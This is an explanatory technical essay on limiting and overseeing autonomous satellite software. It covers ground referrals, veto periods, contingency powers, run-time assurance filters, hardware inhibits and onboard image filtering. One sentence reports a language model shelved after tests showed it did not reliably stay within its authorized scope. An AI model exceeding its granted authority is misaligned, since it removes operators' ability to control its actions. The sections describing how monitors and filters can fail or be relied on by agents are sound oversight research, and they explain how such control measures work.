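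Another option is a separate detector that compares each new picture with a reference collection and flags the ones that differ. It can withdraw a permission even when the main model is confident. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) points out that flagging a picture does not by itself preserve it for diagnosis. If the satellite refuses to act on an unfamiliar picture and then deletes it to save space, people on the ground can't use it to check whether the refusal was right or to retrain the model.

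## When the satellite must refer to the ground

When a satellite cannot meet one of the conditions for an action, it can drop the action or ask people on the ground to decide. Asking takes time and uses part of a short pass over a ground station, so operators write ground-authority triggers that specify which requests are worth the delay and the contact time.

### What should trigger a referral

| Trigger | Why people should decide | Possible default action |
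|---|---|---|
| The action would exceed a limit | Nobody has assessed a change that large | Take a smaller permitted action, or none |
| Information is missing or contradictory | The ground may have other evidence, such as its own tracking | Hold attitude and postpone any burn |
| The target is uncertain | The action could harm the wrong object | Keep a safe distance and take more pictures |
| Another operator is affected | That operator may have plans the satellite knows nothing about | Stay in the orbit that others expect |
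| The action cannot be undone | Nobody can correct a mistake at the next pass | Keep the file, or leave the device unarmed |
| The onboard check keeps intervening | The software may be faulty, or in conditions nobody tested | Switch to a simpler controller |

If a request would exceed a limit, as with the fire 31 degrees from straight down, people have to change the record or command the action themselves rather than just approve the request.

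Dykstra argues that accountable people must decide in advance which irreversible actions need review and which nobody may delegate, and must revisit those decisions as conditions change. If the software judged reversibility when it acted, it could mistake an irreversible action for a reversible one and skip the review that could have caught the error.

For the last trigger, a reasonable threshold would be three interventions in one orbit, if the onboard check normally alters 1% of the software's commands and the software sends 20 commands per orbit. At that rate, three or more interventions would happen by chance in about one orbit in 1,000, or once every two months. If a fault raised the rate to 10%, they would happen in about one orbit in three. The software need not lose all its authority when this trigger fires. In Shajari's system, an agent whose supporting evidence has weakened may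 keep the authority to analyse and recommend while losing the authority to act.

The satellite must be able to keep up its default action for as long as the ground might take to answer. In the JPL study *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) point out that a lander with a fault typically stops and waits for help, while a spacecraft flying past a planet cannot "stop flying" and may be lost without a quick response. A satellite in Earth orbit can stop taking pictures, and one approaching another spacecraft may be able to wait at a hold point. But a default can become harmful over time. Postponing a drag-correction burn for one orbit hardly matters, but after weeks of postponed burns the satellite may have left its assigned slot.

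### A referral from request to report

Suppose the satellite has ten-minute ground contacts starting at 12:00, 13:36, 15:12 and 16:48. At 12:53 its software proposes a 1 cm/s forward burn to regain height lost to drag. The burn is within every change limit, but the star tracker and Sun sensor readings differ by 8 degrees, and the information condition allows only 5.

The software writes a numbered request that describes the burn, the condition that failed, the version of the delegation record and the latest time at which the burn would still be useful. It attaches evidence, including timestamped readings from both sensors, the power from the solar panels and the predicted orbit with and without the burn. Meanwhile, the satellite defaults to postponing the burn, holding its attitude and taking scheduled images that don't depend on the suspect reading.

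The request reaches the ground at 13:36. Engineers see that the power from the panels is consistent with the star tracker's reading, and they suspect that sunlight reflected from Earth has skewed the Sun sensor's reading. They need half an hour to check, and by then the satellite is out of view, so they can't reply until 15:12. They approve this one burn, provided that the star tracker and gyro readings agree within 1 degree. The approval expires at 16:48.

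Before burning, the satellite rechecks every other condition. It burns at 15:40, nearly three hours after the request. At 16:48 it reports the measured change in speed, its new orbit and the approval number it used. That number also prevents a second burn if operators miss the acknowledgement and send their approval again.

If the operators change their minds at 15:30, they cannot reach the satellite before it burns. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for networks of AI agents, addresses this problem by giving each permission an expiry and a maximum acceptable delay for withdrawing it. It recommends that high-risk permissions be short-lived and that agents check them online. A satellite can make that check only while it is in contact, so operators who want the option to cancel until the last moment should schedule the burn during a pass.

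### How long an answer takes

A satellite with 10 minutes of contact in every 96-minute orbit is out of contact for the other 86. If the software sends a request at a random moment in that gap, the request waits 43 minutes on average, and up to 86, before anyone can see it. If people cannot answer before the pass ends, their answer has to wait for the next pass, which starts 96 minutes after the first began. The total wait is then 139 minutes on average and 182 at most.

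Because Earth turns beneath the satellite, a single ground station usually can't contact it on every orbit. With eight evenly spaced ten-minute passes a day, a request that arises between passes waits 85 minutes on average. Uneven spacing makes the average wait longer, because a request is more likely to arise in a long gap than a short one. If the gaps alternate between 1 hour and 4 hours 40 minutes, there are still eight passes a day, but the average wait rises to about two hours.

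Relay satellites can remove much of this wait. A relay in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, has a clear line to a satellite in the 96-minute orbit at least 58% of the time, and the longest gap is about 40 minutes. Two relays on opposite sides of Earth leave no gap. Sending a request and an answer through a relay adds about half a second of travel time.

That assumes the relay has spare capacity and the satellite can point an antenna at it, which may not be true after a fault. Relays can also restrict when data can be sent. Castano and colleagues note that landers on other planets often send data through orbiters, so operators have to plan around the orbiters' contact windows. A relay also does not shorten the half hour the engineers spent on the Sun sensor, and it is of little use at night if nobody is on duty.

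### What people need in order to judge a request

Castano and colleagues designed tools for operating an imagined spacecraft at Neptune and its moon Triton. They concluded that operators need to know what people have asked the spacecraft to achieve, what state it is in, and why its software made each decision.

When a spacecraft follows a fixed schedule, engineers can compare its telemetry with a single prediction. Autonomous software may respond in many acceptable ways, which makes a fault harder to recognise. The JPL tools would therefore run thousands of simulations, group similar outcomes and help operators find the group closest to what the spacecraft did.

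The link to the ground may be too slow to carry all the evidence. For example, if the software finds no plume of gas on Triton, there may have been none, or the detection threshold may have been too high. The images that could show which is true may be too large to send. Researchers propose estimating which explanation is more likely from the detector's error rates, the expected frequency of plumes and telemetry from several observations.

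Six people, two of them from the research team, tried mock-ups of the tools over three days while a facilitator operated the screens. The group planned to photograph a newly discovered plume only if the software found that it was still active. In the simulated flight the plume was there, but the camera then reset, and the spacecraft photographed only the less important of the features already on its list.

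The participants generally managed their tasks. One scientist wanted better predictions sooner, because the early ones had not shown that the chance of completing all three observations was 2%, and the team could have spent a month arguing over which to drop. Another felt that a new observation had compromised theirs, whose chance of success fell from almost 100% to 70%.

The study was small and did not measure whether people made correct decisions. The participants were planning and reviewing a flyby, not answering urgent requests. It still suggests that a request should include the likely results of approval and refusal, and whose work approval would put at risk. On the wildfire satellite, that might be the customer waiting for the reservoir image.

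Evidence sent with a request helps only if operators have time to read it. If 100 satellites each send four requests a day and each request takes five minutes to judge, reviewing them takes about 33 hours of work a day. With only one person on duty around the clock, that person would have to approve many requests with barely a glance. Even with enough staff, operators who find that 98 of every 100 requests should be approved may stop checking for the two that should be rejected.

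Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already approve rules instead of every individual action. If operators keep approving the same kind of turn, they could add it to the envelope and save their attention for harder cases. They should first review a sample of those approvals carefully, because a long run of approvals may only show that people had stopped checking. Supervisors could also include a few practice requests that ought to be refused and count how many the operators catch.

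### When silence counts as consent

Another way to reduce the work is a veto period. The satellite announces an action, waits for a set time and goes ahead unless someone objects. With explicit approval, it acts only after it receives a yes.

The difficulty with a veto period is that the satellite cannot tell why it has received no veto. The operators may agree, they may not have looked, the announcement may never have reached them, or their veto may never have reached the satellite.

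A link can also fail in only one direction. AstroForge, an American asteroid-mining company, launched a small satellite called Brokkr-1 in April 2023. At the last contact, on 16 May 2024, the company received telemetry but could not get a working command link, according to its *An update on Missions 1 and 2*. Operators in that position could read a satellite's announcement of a planned action but have no way to stop it.

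Suppose operators would refuse 100 of every 1,000 requests, and one exchange in five fails on the way to the operators or back. A veto period would let 20 unwanted actions go ahead. Requiring explicit approval would prevent these, but the satellite would miss 180 actions that the operators wanted. The veto period is therefore better if an unwanted action does less than nine times as much harm as a missed one.

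The figure of nine is the ratio of good requests to bad ones, so it would be the same if only one exchange in a hundred failed. When an exchange fails, the satellite is in effect deciding alone.

This calculation assumes that failures affect good and bad requests equally, which may be far too optimistic. A failing power supply could disable the radio and also corrupt the readings that prompted a request. If half the requests during link failures were bad, requiring explicit approval would be better whenever an unwanted action did more harm than a missed one.

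A veto period is safer if it starts only when the satellite receives an acknowledgement from the ground, and if the satellite goes ahead only when the command link is still working at the end of the period. The acknowledgement would have to come from a person, because an automatic one doesn't show that anyone read the request. Even with these precautions, a veto period is better suited to deleting routine images than to a burn near another operator's satellite.

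### When contact is lost

The sharpest disagreement is over long losses of contact. On one view, losing contact must never widen a satellite's authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* supports this for software agents in general, since an agent that needs more authority has to obtain a new grant. A practical reason is that the fault that cut off contact may also have damaged the sensors the satellite would need to act alone. Another is that if losing contact gave the satellite more authority, an opponent could trigger the change by jamming the radio.

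The opposing view is that a jammed or distant spacecraft must act on its own because nobody else can act for it. Sedaro, which sells autonomy software for satellites, describes space as congested and contested, and calls such software "essential" for commercial success and strategic advantage. NASA argues that real-time autonomy becomes essential as communication networks fill up and missions travel farther. It plans to test AstroNav, which updates a spacecraft's navigation on board, on a lunar mission in late 2027.

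*LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024) lists situations in which NASA sees autonomy as a key enabler, including decisions that must be made faster than the communication link allows. A radio signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so a spacecraft could not get an answer from the ground during a brief flyby of Triton.

A distant spacecraft may have to make decisions onboard even if its software is not good at them. Maranto put a language model in charge of simulated missions in a spaceflight game and found that it planned less well as the missions grew more complex. Newer models may do better, but Maranto's advice to choose the model's level of authority carefully would still apply. AstroNav shows that better information can make a spacecraft less dependent on the ground without giving it more authority to act on that information.

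The strongest case for the second view rests on what a satellite needs when it loses contact, but people can provide for those needs in advance. They can include *contingency powers* in the envelope, permissions that apply only after a stated loss of contact. For the wildfire satellite, operators might specify that after four missed contacts in a row, or about six hours, it may switch to its spare receiver, turn on a radio beacon and stop optional imaging. After three days, they might also let it make a burn that would normally need an answer from the ground, but only to return to its assigned slot, and with a total limit of 5 cm/s. These powers would end when contact returned, and the satellite would report everything it had done under them.

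If 5% of contacts failed at random, four misses in a row would happen about once in 30 years. Real failures cluster, so such runs will be more common, and the early powers should be ones that do little harm if the satellite uses them by mistake.

The satellite may still do more after a silence than before it, and someone who holds the first view could object to this. But people have chosen the extra actions and their limits, so jamming cannot enable any action that they did not approve. Operators should assume that an opponent can cause the silence that permits these actions, and should allow only actions that would be useless to an opponent. Acting against the source of the jamming would also raise questions of military responsibility. The Aerospace Corporation warns that attackers could also use false sensor data to force a spacecraft into safe mode needlessly.

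Contingency powers cannot rescue every spacecraft. Wall (2026) reports in *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft* that Starfish, NASA and Astro Digital judged the Otter spacecraft unrecoverable after a fault in orbit. Onboard software cannot use additional authority if it has no power or working computer.

### Odin and Autonomy-1

AstroForge had trouble contacting its Odin probe, which it launched towards an asteroid on 26 February 2025. The company had built the probe in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and given it a 30% chance of success. Snowden writes in *Odin't*, the company's account of the mission, that the main ground station, in Australia, had technical problems during the most valuable hours. An amateur operator in Germany picked up the first signal about seven hours after launch.

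A day into the flight, the team found that one station was transmitting with the wrong polarisation, meaning its radio waves had the wrong orientation for Odin's antenna. Another had the wrong pointing coordinates. The team tried to command Odin for more than 18 hours a day, but at 36 hours saw no further sign that it was receiving anything.

Snowden says Odin's computer responded to commands at one point, so the link worked at least briefly. The leading theory is that the solar panels did not fully open, leaving Odin in a safe mode with too little power to communicate properly. Odin may instead have been tumbling, so that its antenna pointed at Earth only for moments. Neither theory is confirmed, and for much of the first day errors at the ground stations could also have explained the silence.

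Odin's power amplifier, which strengthens the radio signal, was not set to switch on by default. AstroForge now plans for its spacecraft to be in view of at least two ground stations when they start up and to send a beacon automatically. Sending a beacon is a sound default for any satellite that has not heard from its operators, since it can restore contact without giving the software more authority over anything else.

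Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*, reports that the company's Autonomy-1 mission is meant to receive no commands from the ground after it separates from its rocket. The spacecraft would only send data to Earth, so it would not need a command receiver.

If the satellite accepted no commands from the ground, a broken command link could not end the mission, and nobody could use the link to take control of the spacecraft. But people on the ground could not answer a request, veto an action or withdraw a permission. They might see a mistake develop in the telemetry and be unable to correct it. Every decision that the satellite would normally refer to the ground would need a default action good enough for the rest of the mission.

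A private probe that puts nobody else at risk may be a reasonable place to try software that needs no commands. Such software would be much harder to justify in a crowded orbit, where other operators might need someone to move the satellite. Odin is also weak evidence for the design, because if its panels failed to open, it would have run short of power even with such software.

Autonomy-1 was still a plan in September 2026, with launch due in 2027. AstroForge intends to fly its autonomy software, Solo, on another probe, DeepSpace-2, first. Solo would run in shadow mode, making decisions without controlling the spacecraft. DeepSpace-2 was fully assembled by June 2026 and due to launch late that year, according to isstracker.pl's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*. The shadow flight would let engineers compare Solo's choices with their own while they can still send commands.

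## How the limits are enforced on board

The limits in an envelope have no effect until something on the satellite checks each command against them. Engineers could leave this to the model that proposes the commands, by writing the limits into its instructions or lowering its score in training when it exceeds them. That makes a breach less likely but still possible. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026 after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

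It is safer to have a separate program between the model and the equipment enforce the limits. Such a program can be far simpler than the model, which makes it easier to verify. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt to verify a model directly. Working with researchers at Stanford, the team proved that a small neural network would always dock its simulated spacecraft without crashing it, from any starting point within a set region. But the spacecraft moved in only two dimensions, and the team concedes that such proofs work only for networks with few inputs and outputs and for fairly simple motion.

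In the STARS programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Hobbs and colleagues mainly used run-time assurance, a separate onboard check that passes, alters or replaces a controller's command to keep the satellite within set limits. The check does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers can keep it when they retrain the model or replace it with a script or a human pilot. The team calls safe mode a rudimentary form of run-time assurance, and developed checks that correct a bad command while the satellite continues its mission.

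### The safe set

A run-time assurance filter needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can test. Let *x* be the satellite's state, a list of numbers such as its position, speed, attitude and battery charge. For each limit *i*, engineers write a function $h_i(x)$ that gives the margin left before the satellite breaks that limit. The margin is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. If there are *M* limits, the safe set is

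$$C_S = \{x : h_i(x) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i = 1, \dots, M\}$$

In other words, a state is safe if it has no negative margin.

The margins have to allow for what the satellite can still do. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, simulate 12 kg satellites that inspect another spacecraft and must keep their centres at least 10 metres from its centre. Each has a thrust of 1 newton, which can slow it by about 0.078 m/s every second after allowing for orbital motion. A satellite that is 13 metres away and closing at 1 m/s has not broken the 10-metre rule. But it needs 6.4 metres to stop and has only 3, so it is certain to break the rule. Dunlap and colleagues therefore use

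$$h(x) = \sqrt{2a(d - 10)} - s$$

where *d* is the distance in metres, *s* is the closing speed and *a* is the braking the satellite can count on. The square root is the highest speed from which it can still stop in time. At 13 metres that is 0.68 m/s, so the margin at 1 m/s is negative and the state is outside the safe set.

### Switching and smallest correction

The simplest filter switches between two controllers. If $u_{des}$ is the command the model wants and $u_{act}$ is the command the satellite carries out, then

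$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{des}) \in C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi(x, u_{des})$ is the state the filter predicts if the satellite carries out the model's command, and $u_b$ is a command from a backup controller that engineers have already verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) plots simulated approaches in which a filter of this kind switches to the backup to keep a spacecraft at least 500 metres from its target.

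A switching filter is easy to understand, but it discards the model's whole command even if only a small part was unsafe. The other main type looks for the closest safe command:

$$u_{act} = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\; \lVert u_{des} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha(h_i(x)) \geq 0 \text{ for every } i$$

*U* is the set of commands that the thrusters or wheels can carry out, and $\lVert u_{des} - u \rVert^2$ is the squared difference between the model's command, $u_{des}$, and a candidate command, $u$. Of the candidates that meet every condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the model's command, so it leaves safe commands unchanged.

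In the conditions, $\dot{h}_i(x,u)$ is the rate at which the margin on limit *i* would change under command *u*. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin. A satellite far from a limit may therefore move towards it quickly, but must slow its approach as the margin shrinks and stop it when the margin reaches zero.

### A command for 0.4 m/s

Suppose operators let a satellite approach another spacecraft at no more than 0.05 m/s plus 0.002 per second times the distance. At 100 metres, the limit is

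$$0.05 + 0.002 \times 100 = 0.25 \text{ m/s}$$

If the model commands 0.4 m/s, the filter that makes the smallest correction reduces it to 0.25 m/s in the same direction. A switching filter would discard the command and might stop the satellite.

In practice the filter usually controls thrust, because a satellite cannot change its speed instantly. If the satellite is heading straight for its target with speed *s* and acceleration *a*, the margin $h = 0.05 + 0.002d - s$ changes at a rate of $-0.002s - a$. With α equal to 0.1 times the margin, the condition becomes

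$$a \leq 0.1h - 0.002s$$

At 100 metres and 0.20 m/s, the margin is 0.05 m/s, so the satellite may accelerate by at most 4.6 mm/s every second. If the model commands 20 mm/s every second, the filter reduces it to 4.6. At 0.25 m/s the margin is zero, and the satellite has to slow by at least 0.5 mm/s every second, because the speed limit falls as the satellite gets closer.

A satellite that always travels at the speed limit takes about 10 minutes 40 seconds to go from 100 metres to 10 metres, compared with less than four minutes at 0.4 m/s. But it is moving at only 0.07 m/s when it arrives, which leaves much more time to react to a fault.

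The filter enforces whatever numbers people give it. Dunlap and colleagues use the same kind of limit but start from 0.2 m/s instead of 0.05 m/s. Their limit at 100 metres is about 0.405 m/s, so the request for 0.4 m/s would pass unchanged.

The filter must also finish its calculation before the next command is due. In tests on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, the STARS team's networks and most versions of its filter each took well under 2 milliseconds. A controller that issues ten commands a second has 100 milliseconds for each.

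### Eleven limits, and why fuel is different

The STARS paper says that its filters enforce 14 constraints but lists 11. The difference may come from counting some constraints more than once, since Dunlap and colleagues treat the speed limit along each of three axes as a separate constraint.

Five of the 11 limits govern the satellite's path. It must not collide with the spacecraft it inspects or with another inspector, must slow down as it approaches, and must not stray too far or exceed a maximum speed along any axis. It must also stay on a path that would avoid a collision if its thrusters failed. Another four govern its attitude. It must keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, maintain contact with a ground station, point its panels to generate enough power, and not turn too fast. The last two cap the temperature of its parts and its total fuel use.

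A filter can enforce some of these limits by issuing its own commands as well as by blocking the agent's. For example, a filter with the power constraint could turn the satellite's panels towards the Sun even if an agent like Whitney and Melville's chose to drift. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) simulates a filter that uses reaction wheels to enforce several attitude limits at once.

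The fuel limit does not fit this method. When a satellite gets too close to another, the filter can fire the thrusters to restore the margin, but no command can restore spent fuel. If the filter waited until the fuel margin reached zero, it could meet the fuel limit only by keeping the thrusters off, leaving no thrust to enforce the other limits.

Dunlap and colleagues use a filter that predicts how much fuel the backup controller would need to reach a parking orbit, a closed path around the other spacecraft that the satellite can follow without thrust. If letting the model continue would leave too little fuel for that transfer, the filter switches to the backup and does not return control to the model until a stated condition is met. For example, if the fuel limit is 20 m/s of velocity change and the transfer takes 0.5 m/s, the filter would need to switch by the time the satellite has used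 19.5 m/s.

In a test with a controller designed to waste fuel, the filter took over before the satellite reached the limit, and fuel use then stopped. The parking orbit keeps the two spacecraft apart, but it may violate other constraints, such as the one that protects sensors from the Sun. The simulation leaves out air drag, which could gradually change a real parking orbit, so operators would still need a small fuel reserve.

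### Agents that came to depend on the filter

Engineers can also use the filter during training so that the agent never experiences a crash, but the agent may then not learn to avoid one. Hobbs and colleagues report that agents become dependent on the filter unless training reinforces safe behaviour, for instance by penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes.

The experimental results behind this finding are more mixed. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained ten agents for each arrangement, each with a different random seed, and tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table shows how often agents docked successfully after training with one learning method and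 a switching filter.

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the agents trained without a penalty did well only while the filter was correcting them. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty did just as well without the filter as with it, while agents trained without a penalty did poorly either way. The pendulum agents did not become dependent on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence, but that whether a particular agent develops it depends partly on chance.

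The size of the penalty may also matter. The docking agents lost 0.001 points for each step in which the filter intervened and gained 1 point for docking, so an agent that relied on the filter for 300 steps would lose only 0.3 points. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalties.

An agent that depends on the filter to correct its actions is a problem even if the filter is always on in flight. The agent keeps pushing against the limits, so a small error in a limit or a sensor reading is more likely to cause harm. The filter's frequent interventions would also set off the trigger that refers a misbehaving agent to the ground, or hide a new fault among the usual corrections.

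The best results came from training without a filter and penalising each breach of a limit. This is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and engineers can add the filter before flight. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairing the filter with a monitor that predicts when the agent's performance is about to decline.

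### Testing Glass Box

The CubeSat verifier in *Glass Box at Orbit*, published in June 2026, tests each proposed action against six constraints, then approves it, flags it as a minor violation or blocks it as a serious one. It does not calculate the closest safe command, so it is simpler than systems that do.

| Constraint | Test | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power margin | Solar power exceeds the load by at least 0.5 watts | Flag |
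| Temperature | Between −20°C and 70°C | Block |
| Collision | Probability below 1 in 10,000 | Block |
| Battery | Charge above 20% | Block |
| Radiation | Chance of memory errors within a set limit | Flag |
| Confidence | Model's uncertainty within a set limit | Flag |

In the paper's worked example, the satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow. Its panels produce 4.20 watts, its equipment uses 3.70 watts and its battery is at 31%. The AI proposes to search images for wildfires, which would use another 0.52 watts. The action passes five of the six tests but fails the power test, because the load would exceed the solar power by 0.02 watts. The check therefore flags the action and postpones the search by six minutes.

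The paper says the satellite will be back in sunlight by then. But if the shadow begins in three minutes, the satellite will have been in shadow for three minutes when the search starts. In the paper's 550 km orbit, inclined 28.5 degrees to the equator, each pass through the shadow lasts roughly 27 to 36 minutes. The search would fail the power test again, this time by more than 4 watts, and would have to wait at least half an hour.

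The battery test has a related weakness. As printed, it checks the current charge rather than the charge after the action. Suppose the battery holds 20 watt-hours and the shadow lasts 36 minutes. At 31% charge the satellite passes the test, but its ordinary equipment alone would drain the battery to 19.9% by the end of the shadow, and running the search throughout would drain it to 18.3%. A separate rule forbids AI processing below 20%, but by then the satellite has already used the charge. The paper's power model can forecast the battery level, so designers could apply the test to the lowest level forecast before the satellite returns to sunlight.

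The collision test relies on public orbital data from Space-Track, a US government service, and these may be too coarse. For two objects on course for a direct hit, the calculated probability of collision is about

$$P \approx \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where *R* is the sum of the objects' radii and σ is the typical error in their relative position, in each of the two directions across the line of approach. If *R* is 5 metres and σ is 1 km, the probability is about 1 in 80,000. That is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the check would approve a manoeuvre even if the best estimate were a direct hit. With objects of this size, the test could block a manoeuvre only if σ were below about 350 metres. Designers should therefore treat a large σ as a failed information condition instead of evidence of safety.

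The design also gives every approved action an explanation score, which is meant to tell operators why the satellite acted. Each constraint counts as 1 if the action passes it and 0 if it fails, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$E = \sum_i w_i c_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $c_i$ is the result for constraint *i* and $w_i$ is its weight. Since the check approves an action only if it passes every constraint, every approved action appears to score exactly 1. An action taken with the battery at 21% gets the same score as one taken at 90%. The wildfire search scores 0.70 only because it failed the power test, and knowing that it failed that test is more informative than the score. Operators would learn more from the measured margins, which the design also logs.

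The paper proves that the time needed for its tests grows in proportion to the number of constraints, whatever the size of the model. However, the confidence test runs the model 20 times to estimate its uncertainty, which takes longer with a larger model. The satellite must also send each flagged anomaly to the ground within two orbits, but it cannot guarantee this if no antenna is in view. *Glass Box at Orbit* reports no flight tests or hardware measurements, so it is best read as a proposed design.

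### Inhibits in hardware

All these filters are software, so a frozen processor or a programming error could disable them. A hardware inhibit is a physical barrier between a source of energy and the device that uses it, such as an open relay in the circuit that powers a thruster valve. While the relay is open, no current can reach the valve, whatever command the software sends.

A thruster might have two valves in series, each opened by its own relay. The onboard software could open one, and operators could open the other by radio through a circuit that bypasses the main computer. The thruster would fire only with both valves open, so even faulty software could not fire it unless operators had armed it.

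Hardware can also enforce simple change limits. One newton of thrust changes the speed of a 12 kg satellite by 8.3 cm/s every second. To limit each burn to 1 cm/s, a hard-wired timer would need to close the valve after 0.12 seconds. NEAR had a timer that limited each firing. A second timer could add up the firing time and close the valve when the total reaches 3.6 seconds, which is equivalent to 30 cm/s. Only the ground should be able to reset that timer.

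Two inhibits help most if they fail independently. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, both fail in one case in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single fault, such as a short circuit in a shared cable, defeats both, the combined risk is about a hundred times higher. Designers should therefore give the inhibits separate wiring and power.

An inhibit cannot detect whether a burn is in the wrong direction or another spacecraft is nearby, so it can supplement a filter but not replace one. It can also block firings the satellite needs, such as those that kept LCROSS facing the Sun. Where a satellite has separate thrusters for changing its orbit, operators can inhibit only those and leave attitude control available.

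### What filters cannot fix

A filter that works perfectly can still allow a collision if the satellite is wrong about where it is. NASA's DART spacecraft, a 2005 experiment unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name, was meant to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It ran pre-programmed software with no learned model and could not receive commands. It hit MUBLCOM, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

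DART's main satellite-navigation receiver gave a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 m/s. The software reset its estimate about every three minutes, each time using the same faulty measurement. A laser sensor should have started measuring the distance to the MUBLCOM satellite once DART passed through an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, but DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor continued to supply only the direction to MUBLCOM, so DART could aim at the satellite but not tell how far away it was.

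DART's collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance software and could not take effective action. At the moment of impact, DART was moving towards MUBLCOM at 1.5 m/s, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 m/s.

The speed limit from the earlier example would not have helped. It allows 0.31 m/s at 130 metres, so a filter using DART's estimate would have detected no violation. The true speed was nearly 30 times what the limit allows at contact.

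A filter can allow for small errors. If the distance may be wrong by 10 metres and the speed by 0.03 m/s, the filter should calculate the limit for 90 metres when the estimated distance is 100 metres, then subtract 0.03 m/s. This lowers the limit from 0.25 m/s to 0.20 m/s. DART's error in closing speed was 1.8 m/s, and a margin that large would prevent the satellite from approaching. Protecting against such an error requires a separate measurement of distance that the guidance software does not use.

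The filter can also mispredict how the satellite will move. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such filters certify safety only for an assumed model of the motion and do not let a mission designer set an acceptable probability of a breach.

Filters also cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. None of the 11 constraints in the STARS list covers thruster exhaust, for example, so a satellite could obey them all and still spray the other spacecraft's camera while braking to avoid a collision. The filter would also allow a slow, careful approach to the wrong spacecraft, unless engineers gave it a way to check the target's identity.

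Sometimes the rules conflict and no available command satisfies them all. Dunlap and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations with five inspecting satellites. When one central filter controlled all five, it found a safe command every time. When each satellite had its own filter, 181 runs (about 9%) failed. The failures came from a rule against positions where a satellite would face the Sun if it turned to look at another inspector. A satellite subject to this rule and others could not always accelerate as hard as its filter had assumed, and the other satellites had no information about its conflict.

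A central filter avoids this problem but needs reliable communication among the satellites. When Dunlap and colleagues removed the Sun rule and reran the same cases, the separate filters succeeded every time. Operators therefore need to decide in advance which limits the filter may relax, and in what order. For an inspection mission, they would probably rather risk damaging a camera than risk a collision, so the filter should relax the Sun rule first.

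## Discarding images and choosing new ones

Decisions about images are the least dangerous ones that operators can delegate to onboard software, because a mistake does not damage the satellite or move it out of its planned orbit. How serious a mistake is still depends on what the software does with the image.

Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images a day, can send down 500 and has room to store 6,000. If its software only ranks the images, the most useful 500 go first and people can still ask for any of the others. But the number in storage grows by 500 a day, so storage is full after 12 days. After that, new images have to overwrite old ones, and the ranking determines which images are lost, even if nobody gave the software permission to delete anything.

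Compression is sometimes reversible but can also permanently remove detail, and deletion removes the whole image. Photographing a new scene uses battery charge and camera time, and the satellite may have to skip another scene to do it.

### The cloud filter on PhiSat-1

The European Space Agency flew a neural network for detecting clouds on its small satellite PhiSat-1 in 2020. *CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the network, which gives each image one label, cloudy or not cloudy. Each image shows an area about 30 km across and counts as cloudy if clouds cover at least 70% of it. The satellite was meant to send down only the images labelled not cloudy.

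The researchers wrote before the mission began, so their results come from tests on the ground. Because they had no images from the new camera, they trained the network on images from ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites, altered to resemble what the camera would record. To protect good images, the mission capped wrong rejections at 1.2%, and the team doubled the training penalty for rejecting a clear image.

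The network classified 92% of images correctly and wrongly rejected 1%. The paper's abstract says these results are for the test set of 11,226 images, but according to the results section they cover all 43,092 images, including those used for training. Networks often do better on images they have trained on, so the test set alone might have given worse figures. The wrongly rejected images made up 1% of all images, but about 1.7% of the clear ones.

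Clouds can block a satellite's view as much as two-thirds of the time, according to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025). At that rate, about 333 of every 1,000 images would be clear. If the filter deletes 1% of the clear images, the satellite loses about three, or five or six at CloudScout's rate of 1.7%.

CloudScout also detected 83% of cloudy images. At that rate, the filter would delete about 554 of the 667 cloudy images, and the satellite would send roughly 440 images instead of 1,000. Losing six clear images to free more than half of the radio link seems worthwhile.

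### When the lost images are all of one kind

A filter that mistakenly discards a few clear images is worth using only if those images are typical of the clear ones. If 1% of clear images show wildfire smoke, a filter could delete all of them, keep every other clear image, and still have an error rate of only 1% on clear images. That filter would be excellent for mapping farmland but useless to a fire service looking for smoke.

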